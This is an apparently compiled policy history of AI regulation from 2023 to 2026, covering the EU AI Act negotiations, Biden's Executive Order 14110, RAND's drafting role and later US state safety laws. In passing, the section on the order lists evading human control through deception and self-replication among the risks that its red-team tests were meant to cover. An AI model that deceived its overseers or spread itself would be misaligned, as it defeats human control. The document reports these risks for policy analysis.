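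The day after that article appeared, Mozilla's president presented the organisation's views on privacy and liability to one of Chuck Schumer's forums. His submission, Surman (2023), *AI Insight Forum*, also mentions that Mozilla was one of the ten foundations behind the $200 million pledge for work on AI's present effects. Mozilla belonged to the AI ethics groups as much as to the open-source advocates, and it opposed licensing without having a model to sell. In March 2024, during the consultation on open weights required by Biden's order, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of model weights.

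Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance on 5 December with more than 50 other organisations, among them the chipmakers AMD and Intel, Hugging Face, NASA and many universities. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, *Fortune*, 2023) presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. Notable absentees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia (Maginative, *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance*). The alliance planned to inform policymakers about the benefits and risks of AI, but it launched only three days before EU negotiators finished their deal on the AI Act.

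### Old arguments and new interests

Much of the coalition's case predated ChatGPT. Defenders of free software had already secured an exemption for software-sharing platforms in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and the Commission had included others in two 2022 proposals on product liability and the security of digital products. Mozilla had spent five years working on what it called trustworthy AI. By June 2023, the Parliament's draft of the AI Act already exempted many open-source components.

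The exemption left out foundation models, and the coalition had to improvise a response. LAION wrote its letter after hearing what the Parliament planned. Open Future said in July that the Parliament's text had prompted its joint paper with EleutherAI. The groups still produced a usable proposal in about six weeks, with basic duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for models that a company sold or that passed a threshold, which a new EU AI Office would set and revise.

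In Washington the coalition had no licensing bill to defeat in 2023, because none came close to a vote.

Several members stood to gain from openness. Hugging Face hosted more than 250,000 models. AMD and Intel competed with Nvidia to sell chips, and would benefit if more companies ran models on their own hardware. IBM, already an opponent of licensing, had business customers that might build on open models. Microsoft rented out computing power, so it could profit from whichever model its customers chose. It had proposed licences and backed OpenAI, but it was also Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2 and owned GitHub, which signed the July paper.

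EleutherAI and LAION were nonprofits that had published models and data long before Meta took up the cause. Volunteer groups like these needed relief from paperwork that they had no staff to do, whereas Meta could afford the paperwork but needed the freedom to publish ever more powerful models.

### The European fight over foundation models

Few organisations in Europe had asked for no rules at all. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 replies from companies, campaign groups, research institutes and others to a 2020 European Commission consultation. Respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 to 5. They also rated their concern about dangers such as discrimination.

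| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research bodies | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |

Businesses wanted somewhat laxer rules than other respondents, but still rated mandatory rules as important. Technology companies did not differ significantly from other businesses. Tallberg and colleagues also found that the gap between business and the rest was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The average business score for mandatory rules fell from about 4.4 where the industry was weakest to about 4.1 where it was strongest. That fits the later resistance from France and Germany, though the difference is small. The consultation closed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it did not cover the main dispute of 2023, which was whether the maker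 of a general model or the company using it should carry the regulatory burden.

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated AI according to its uses. The Parliament wanted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, including proving that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. National governments, represented by Spain, had to agree on a text with the Parliament in closed negotiations called trilogues. In October the negotiators were considering a tiered plan. Makers of ordinary foundation models would have lighter duties, while makers of the most capable models would also have to submit them to outside vetting and show how they reduced risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

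The large companies disagreed about this tiered plan. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published papers the companies had sent to governments. Four days before the press reported the tiers, Microsoft asked for rules on only the most capable models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier, and compared it to inspecting how a factory builds a car when a crash test would be enough. Meta had sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of the draft law's articles.

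On 10 November France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. On 18 November the three governments circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card describing its model's size, intended uses and limits, and the results of bias and security tests. A public body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, and governments would consider them only if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches.

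Germany, France and Italy also rejected the two tiers. According to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023), they feared that customers would trust smaller European firms less if only the big American providers had to follow the code. Yet lobbyists for those smaller firms had spent the summer complaining about the cost of the rules.

One parliamentary official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). The trade association DigitalEurope (2023) backed the governments and warned that putting one AI product on the market could cost a firm of 50 employees more than €300,000. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models would be a "historic failure".

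Jascha Bareis made the best objection to the three governments' plan in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), arguing that it would move the cost from the few companies that build models to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that adapt them. A five-person company that built a recruitment tool on Mistral's model, for example, would have to show that the tool was fair without knowing what Mistral had trained the model on. Small firms' interests therefore differed depending on whether they made models or used them.

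### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the lobbying counts

Two start-ups had persuaded the governments that Europe could have its own AI champions. Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, raised €105 million within about four weeks. Cédric O, a former minister, had excellent access to President Macron. While in office in 2022, he had said that AI needed more regulation, but in 2023 he wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder later wrote that he had made a suggestion one week and heard it announced at the highest level of the state the next.

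Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with senior German officials, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, ministers and state secretaries. Its founder also attended the cabinet's summer retreat. The company's lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, which became the German position. IBM and OpenAI had used the same argument, which did not distinguish between open and closed models and so would have protected GPT-4 as much as any model made in Heidelberg or Paris.

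Corporate Europe Observatory also counted meetings in Brussels during 2023.

| Officials | Meetings on AI | With industry | With others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 12 with civil society, 1 with academics |
| Members of the European Parliament | 277 | 185 | About one in ten with civil society |

The group compiled these figures before the year ended, and later reported that industry's share of senior Commission meetings for all of 2023 was 78 percent. Industry's share of Members of Parliament's AI meetings rose from 56 percent in 2019–2022 to two-thirds in 2023. The group wants governments to keep large technology companies out of law-making, as they do with tobacco companies, but it took the numbers from public records and explained how it sorted them.

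The counts measure access, not what it achieved. The Parliament, where industry held most of the meetings, passed the toughest text on foundation models. The resistance came from the French, German and Italian governments, and Brussels records do not cover meetings in their capitals. The counts also do not separate companies that defended open weights from those that kept their models closed. The dinner in Paris and the 12 meetings in Germany are better evidence of influence, because the French and German governments then took up the start-ups' requests.

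### What the December deal gave each side

Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and keeps two tiers. Any provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules took effect in August 2025.

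Under the open-source exemption, providers that publish their weights under a free licence need not supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they must still meet the two duties on copyright and training data. Models that count as a systemic risk are not exempt. The licence must also let people use, change and pass on the model freely, and Meta's clause about 700 million users fits that requirement poorly.

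The three governments lost on their main points, because the Act has two tiers and binding duties, and the Commission can fine companies that break them. But the strict duties apply to far fewer models than the Parliament had wanted. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, and concluded that the start-ups and the large companies had captured the process. That conclusion goes too far, because the law put binding safety duties on OpenAI's best product. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said that late improvements had made it acceptable.

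The outcome is closer to the open-source groups' July paper than to the three governments' plan. It is even more lenient on small models, since the groups had accepted a risk assessment for every foundation model in use. The similarity does not prove that the paper influenced the outcome, because Microsoft had also asked for rules aimed at the most capable models, and a compromise between the Parliament and the governments was bound to fall somewhere in the middle. The coalition probably had the most influence on the exemption for open models, because the Parliament had deliberately excluded foundation models from its own version of the exemption, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been arguing for something else.

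| Coalition | What it gained | What it failed to get |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source advocates | Lighter duties for open models below the threshold | Any exemption above it |
| Frontier developers | No licence, and no compulsory outside audit | Freedom from binding rules on their best models |
| Safety advocates | Compulsory testing and incident reports for the most capable models | Approval before release |
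| AI ethics groups | Public summaries of training data | Checks on fundamental rights for every foundation model |
| National-security hawks | Military AI stayed outside the Act, as the Commission had proposed | Little, since they were mostly American and hardly took part |

While debate focused on foundation models, AI ethics groups also lost a dispute over who decides which systems are high-risk. In late October, negotiators agreed in principle to let companies judge for themselves whether a system used in a sensitive field, such as hiring, was high-risk. More than a hundred civil-society organisations had called this a dangerous loophole, and the Parliament's own lawyers had criticised it.

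In February 2024, before the Parliament gave its final approval, Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute its models. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing it for them. This is suggestive, but Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft had already asked for something milder than Mistral wanted. The deal more clearly weakened the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent. A study by the research group SOMO found that 10 of the 12 AI start-ups it examined relied on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google (Euronews, 2025).

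## Whose ideas went into the US executive order of October 2023?

On 30 October 2023, before the EU's negotiators had finished, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. This one ran to about 20,000 words in 13 sections, according to *Harnessing AI for efficient analysis of complex policy documents* (Kramer, Leavens and Scarlat, 2024). Its eight guiding principles included safety, competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, and every coalition could find something it wanted. But some provisions required companies to act, while others only told an official to write a report.

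The table matches the main provisions with the coalitions whose aims they came closest to. A coalition could benefit from a provision without having helped write it.

| Provision | Coalitions it served | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the training, security and testing of very large models | Safety advocates, national-security hawks | Bound companies |
| Reports on very large computing clusters | Safety advocates, hawks | Bound companies and any other owner |
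| Reports on foreigners who rent American computing power for large training runs | Hawks | Bound the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies |
| Guidelines for testing models | Frontier developers, safety advocates | Bound NIST to write them |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Safety advocates, hawks | Bound agencies that fund research |
| Memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI | Hawks | Called for a draft |
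| Minimum safeguards for the government's own AI | AI ethics groups | Bound agencies |
| Guidance on discrimination in hiring and housing | AI ethics groups | Bound agencies to publish it |
| Study of AI in policing, sentencing and prisons | AI ethics groups | Called for a report |
| Consultation on open weights | Open-source advocates | Called for a report |
| Promotion of competition | Open-source advocates, AI ethics groups | Bound agencies in general terms |
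| Faster visas for AI specialists | Frontier developers, hawks | Bound agencies |
| Shared computing power for researchers | Open-source advocates, hawks | Bound the National Science Foundation to start a pilot |

Only the items in the first two rows placed duties directly on companies. Axios' *AI+* (2024) observed that the order largely did not aim to regulate the private sector. AGORA's AI policy database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, also classes the order as applying mainly to government.

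Frontier developers gained most from what Biden left out of the order, since he did not require them to get a licence or an outside audit. He also discouraged federal agencies from banning generative AI outright, so the companies could still sell to a very large customer. He told the State Department to encourage other countries to support voluntary commitments like those the companies had made in July.

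### How the reporting rule worked

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to give presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

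The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. The third was the safety advocates' central fear. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

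Until the Commerce Department worked out a better test, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would just cross that line:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶.

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. This lower threshold did not quite fit the definition, which called for "tens of billions" of parameters. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion units of sequence, would exceed the threshold by using 1.2 × 10²³ operations but have too few parameters to meet the definition.

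Developers had to report three things, and keep the information up to date:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about any problems

NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Companies that had not run such tests had nothing to report, and the order did not let officials stop a release if the results were alarming.

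The hardware rule covered any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast connections between its machines. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. Officials would therefore know where someone could train a covered model within about a month, even if nobody had yet announced one.

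Biden used a different power for the rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies. In his notice to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, he tied them to the continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring the cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their machines to train a large model, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. Microsoft had suggested similar checks in May.

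The order defined the covered models by their capabilities and used compute as a stopgap, which was the approach Altman and Microsoft had favoured. *Frontier AI Regulation* had also proposed starting with compute, so the design could have come from several sources.

### Why an order could not create a licensing agency

A president can direct existing departments to use powers that Congress has given them, but only Congress can set up a new regulator with its own budget and make it illegal to release a model without that regulator's permission. Biden's lawyers acknowledged these limits in the order's final section, which required agencies to carry out the order within existing law and funds. The section also gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a tenant rejected by biased software could not sue a landlord under it.

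The Export Control Reform Act authorized the chip controls, but no comparable law covered the release of a model in the United States. Biden used the Defense Production Act only to find out what companies were building. If he had tried to use it to forbid a release, the developer would probably have had a strong legal case against him.

Biden was also careful with independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The order's definition of an agency excluded them, so he only "encouraged" them to act. As a result, many of the bodies best placed to protect consumers from discrimination and fraud did not have to do what he asked.

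*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes the order as a decentralised approach that mostly added to the work of existing agencies, and contrasts it with proposals in Congress for a more centralised and punitive system. The order came closest to licensing when it gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways of overseeing the training, release or use of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The department could recommend a licence, but Congress would have had to create it.

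A later president can also cancel an executive order without Congress. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

### Civil rights and the government's own AI

AI ethics groups got a section on civil rights and most of the section on how the government uses AI. The civil-rights section relied on existing law. The Justice Department had to gather the heads of the federal civil-rights offices within 90 days to discuss discrimination by automated systems. The housing department had 180 days to explain how fair-housing law applies to software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department had a year to publish guidance on hiring by federal contractors. The attorney general had to report on the use of AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing, police surveillance and attempts to predict crime.

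None of these measures banned any use of AI, although the AI Now Institute had wanted such a ban. In August, campaigners had also asked for a dedicated office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, but the order instead told the division to arrange a meeting.

The rules for government use were stronger. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to set minimum practices for any government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order suggested several practices and named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework as their sources. Under these practices, a benefits agency that uses software to flag possibly fraudulent claims would consult the public, check the quality of its data, test whether the software flags some groups unfairly, tell claimants that it is using AI, keep monitoring the results and have a person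 reconsider refusals.

OMB finished this guidance in March 2024, according to the Center for American Progress. Agencies now had to follow some ideas from the Blueprint, which the White House had published as a nonbinding document a year and a half earlier. The guidance did not bind private landlords, lenders or employers, and it excluded national-security systems.

### Open weights, synthetic DNA and the search for talent

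Open-source advocates mainly got a delay. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and advise the president on what to do about them. It recognised both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. It did not restrict publication, but it did not exempt open models from the reporting rule. A publisher whose model crossed the threshold would have had to report who possessed the weights, which would be impossible to know once the public had downloaded them.

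The biosecurity measures covered laboratories as well as AI. Researchers can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that does not check its orders might sell someone part of a dangerous virus. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening both orders and customers. Agencies that fund biological research would then require grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier that refused would lose much of its academic business, but a privately funded buyer could still use a supplier with no checks.

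Hawks and developers both wanted more skilled people in the country. In the order, Biden asked for faster visa processing and clearer immigration routes for AI specialists. He also ordered a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data they could not afford. Lamberth had wanted Congress to follow more of the NSCAI's advice on both of these subjects, talent and research infrastructure.

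The order directed agencies to watch for dominant firms using their control of chips, computing power or data against rivals. This was close to AI Now's diagnosis, but the order created no new antitrust powers and only encouraged the FTC to consider using the powers it already had.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In mid-December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND, whose staff had taken a licensing plan to Congress in April, had also helped write the order. Senator Ted Cruz, in a 2024 letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that *Politico* had found that a senior RAND scientist and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were most involved in Section 4, on safety and security. An AI researcher told *Politico* that RAND had proposed key provisions itself instead of helping officials write up their own priorities, and called this an "influence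 operation", as quoted by Liberty Nation, an opinion site.

RAND did not deny taking part, and described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday answered that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Cruz wrote that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had openly admitted helping with the drafting before Biden signed. The Washington Examiner quotes a weaker remark from an internal meeting that October, where Matheny said RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week.

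Cruz also objected to RAND's ties to AI companies. In September 2023, Anthropic had named Matheny one of five members of a trust that oversees the company, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct RAND scientist, sat on OpenAI's board until November. These were conflicts of interest for people advising on AI rules. But the reporting rule would have applied to Anthropic and OpenAI before almost anyone else, and it did nothing to keep smaller rivals out.

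Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND is weaker evidence of influence on the order than it appears. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* dates a $10.5 million gift to October 2023, the month Biden signed the order, so the gift can hardly have paid for most of the drafting. Matheny could spend the money as he chose, and he divided it among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

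Cruz's most testable claim was that the order contained all six recommendations Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) lists them.

| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and identify anyone using them for a very large training run | Required reports, but only on much larger clusters; planned identity checks for foreign customers |
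| Require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to protect them from theft | Used the same threshold, but required developers only to report their protections |
| Have independent assessors review frontier models, and hold back unsafe ones | Nothing comparable |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing general; a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI |
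| Make suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that produce it check their customers | Wrote customer checks into a framework backed by research grants |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Included screening in the same framework, without setting a length |

Cruz was therefore wrong about two of the six, and the order weakened the other four. The best chips of 2023 performed roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold, ten times Alstott's figure. The independent assessment, which Alstott compared to the government's review of rocket launches, was effectively a licence, which an executive order could not have created.

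The remaining similarities still make some influence likely. Both documents include the number 10²⁶, reports on clusters and screening of synthetic DNA. RAND had the beginnings of the plan before GPT-4 came out. In his 8 March testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested tracking high-performance computing hardware and investing more in biosecurity. Alstott's September list is weaker evidence, because the White House had been working on the order since at least August. If he was already advising officials by then, he may have told the Senate about ideas those officials had accepted or even suggested.

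No published account identifies who wrote which clause, or shows whether RAND supplied the ideas or only the wording. The hiring records that the *Examiner* obtained about Ben Buchanan do not answer either question. Other people also shaped the order. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, credited Barack Obama with helping to set the administration's frame of mind, according to Blaze News. Even by *Politico*'s account, RAND worked mainly on one section, so its work does not explain the provisions on civil rights, workers and government use.

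### Did safety win?

Critics with very different politics thought that safety had dominated the order. Pirate Wires, a publication that wanted more emphasis on America's lead, complained that under Biden "safety always came first". The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the pause letter, told Ars Technica that "weird AI doomer discourse" had got into the order. The order does not mention extinction, but its lists of dangers include evading human control and self-replication.

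Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), the best published count, found 150 separate requirements in the order and sorted them by subject. The largest single category was hiring AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements, or 14 percent. Equity and civil rights was also among the largest. Safety came to 23 requirements, or 15 percent, but only because the paper combined three categories: testing standards, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction. Whether safety ranks first therefore depends on how broadly one defines it.

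Counting the requirements in so long a text is also difficult. Chun and colleagues refer to "over 100" tasks. When Kramer and colleagues gave three experienced policy analysts four hours to extract lists from the order, such as everything due within six months, the analysts found on average only 77 percent of the items. Stanford HAI itself warned that requirements vary greatly in scale. A requirement that officials write a guide to hiring data scientists counts as much as one that made companies disclose their most sensitive safety tests.

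Safety had a clearer advantage in deadlines. Ninety percent of the requirements in the safety section had one, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. This matters because Stanford's earlier research had found that agencies carried out, or at least could publicly show they had carried out, many more of the tasks with deadlines than of those without.

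If only binding duties on private companies count as adoption, safety advocates and hawks did best, because the reporting rule was the only provision that imposed one directly. But that rule was the mildest part of the safety advocates' programme, without the licence or independent tests they also wanted. If duties on government also count, AI ethics groups did about as well. The safeguards they won applied to software already in use, whereas the reporting rule's 10²⁶ threshold probably covered no existing model. Frontier developers and open-source advocates also did well, because the order left out the rules they most feared.

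The press paid more attention to a secretive think tank, a billionaire's foundation and fears that AI could end the world than to rules for tenant-screening software, because they made a better story. This coverage did not reflect the number of provisions on each subject or their legal force. The Daily Beast, for example, reported that RAND had heavily shaped the order and that NIST had created the AI Safety Institute as part of it, although the order does not mention an AI safety institute.

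## Which gains lasted after 2023?

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo anything that might hold back American AI. Other gains from 2023 were harder to remove because they depended on a statute, on an institution the new administration found useful, or on Congress having passed no law.

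| Gain | Main beneficiaries | What it rested on | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government on very large models | Safety advocates, hawks | The executive order | Lost at federal level; some states now require similar disclosures |
| A federal institute that tests frontier models | Safety advocates, frontier developers | A decision by the Commerce Department | Survives under another name |
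| Safeguards for the government's own AI | AI ethics groups | The order, with older statutes behind it | Partly kept in guidance of 2025 |
| No licence needed to release a model | Frontier developers | The absence of a law | Still no licensing law, but Congress has bills before it |
| Freedom to publish weights | Open-source advocates | The absence of a law | Still legal, with the 2025 action plan's support |
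| EU duties on the most capable models | Safety advocates | A statute | In force since August 2025 |
| Controls on chip sales to China | Hawks | A statute of 2018 | In force after several changes |

### What outlived the order

Safety advocates and hawks lost the reporting rule. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could demand the same information.

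AI ethics groups kept more of their gains than the revocation suggested. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's guidance on government AI with its own. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects, keep a person in charge and let people appeal. The new guidance left out Biden's specific instructions on algorithmic discrimination. The office had to replace the old guidance rather than just cancel it, because laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required it to tell agencies how to use AI. That requirement therefore did not result from the campaigning of 2023.

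The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, without a statute authorizing it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted at the time. Britain had already renamed its own body the AI Security Institute that February. CAISI continued to test models, with more emphasis on cyberattacks, weapons and foreign systems. It was useful to hawks, and companies had little reason to fight an agency that could not block their releases.

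In March 2026 the White House was still telling Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as IAPP's *A View from DC* reports. The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April. Until then, according to Bullock (2026, *Congress Should Do Something*), officials had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Trump had revoked Biden's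 order, but his own order brought back pre-release testing, a central part of the safety advocates' programme in 2023.

Companies' promises also returned. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). CBS News reported that Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. At its first meeting the group ordered a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked for a way to report incidents. The safety advocates' 2023 papers had covered all these subjects.

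### Open weights and the argument about China

Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful models with published weights. In July 2024 the department answered that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should monitor the risks. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further by encouraging open-source and open-weight models, while letting developers decide whether to publish.

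The plan promoted open models as useful to start-ups and researchers, as open-source advocates had in 2023, but also as geostrategically valuable. Six months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model that developers around the world adopted. The US government wanted foreign companies that built on free models to use American ones. The hawks' framing had therefore become an argument for publishing weights. In January 2025, Biden's officials had used the same framing to justify controls on the weights of closed models.

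A president can withdraw an action plan as easily as an executive order. But open-source advocates depended less on the plan than other coalitions did on their federal gains, because publishing model weights was already legal. They only had to prevent a majority from forming against them, while safety advocates had to build a majority of their own.

### A veto in California and the laws that followed

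With Congress inactive, safety advocates took their ideas to the states. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill required developers to have safety plans and be able to shut down their models, and it included liability provisions. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it.

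Opposition to the bill united OpenAI with groups that had disagreed with it about licensing a year earlier. Meta and open-source developers feared being held responsible for what others did with models they had published, although amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator said the bill would hurt new companies. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also spoke against it, which made it politically easier for a Democratic governor to reject it.

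These opponents lost in both houses of the legislature, but they needed to persuade only Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection identified a weakness of compute and cost thresholds. The second was close to IBM's 2023 argument that governments should regulate uses of AI.

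After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. Their report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and ways to check companies' claims. Wiener used it to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. It does not require licences or outside audits,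 and it imposes no general duty of care.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The New York law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315.

The main duty in these laws began as a company practice. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do the same. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around requiring developers to publish and carry out such frameworks. OpenAI had described this progression from voluntary practice to law in May 2023, although a state completed it instead of Congress. A company still chooses much of what its framework contains, so the laws' effect depends heavily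 on how states check compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The ethics groups' closest equivalent was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of May 2024, which was meant to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It regulated how systems were used, regardless of how much computing power had gone into them. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the cost.

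### The fight over pre-emption

These state laws would last only if the federal government did not override them. Companies and investors who disliked them wanted pre-emption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their AI laws.

Senate rules restrict budget reconciliation bills to budgetary matters. According to Transformer, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to satisfy the rules by making compliance with the moratorium on state AI laws a condition of federal broadband grants. A state that wanted the money could not enforce its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that this held $42 billion "hostage".

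On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. AI ethics groups and safety advocates had opposed it, but so had unions, children's-safety campaigners, most state attorneys general and many Republican governors. Few of these opponents shared a view of AI, but they agreed that states should be able to act while Congress did nothing, and many had a state law they wanted to protect.

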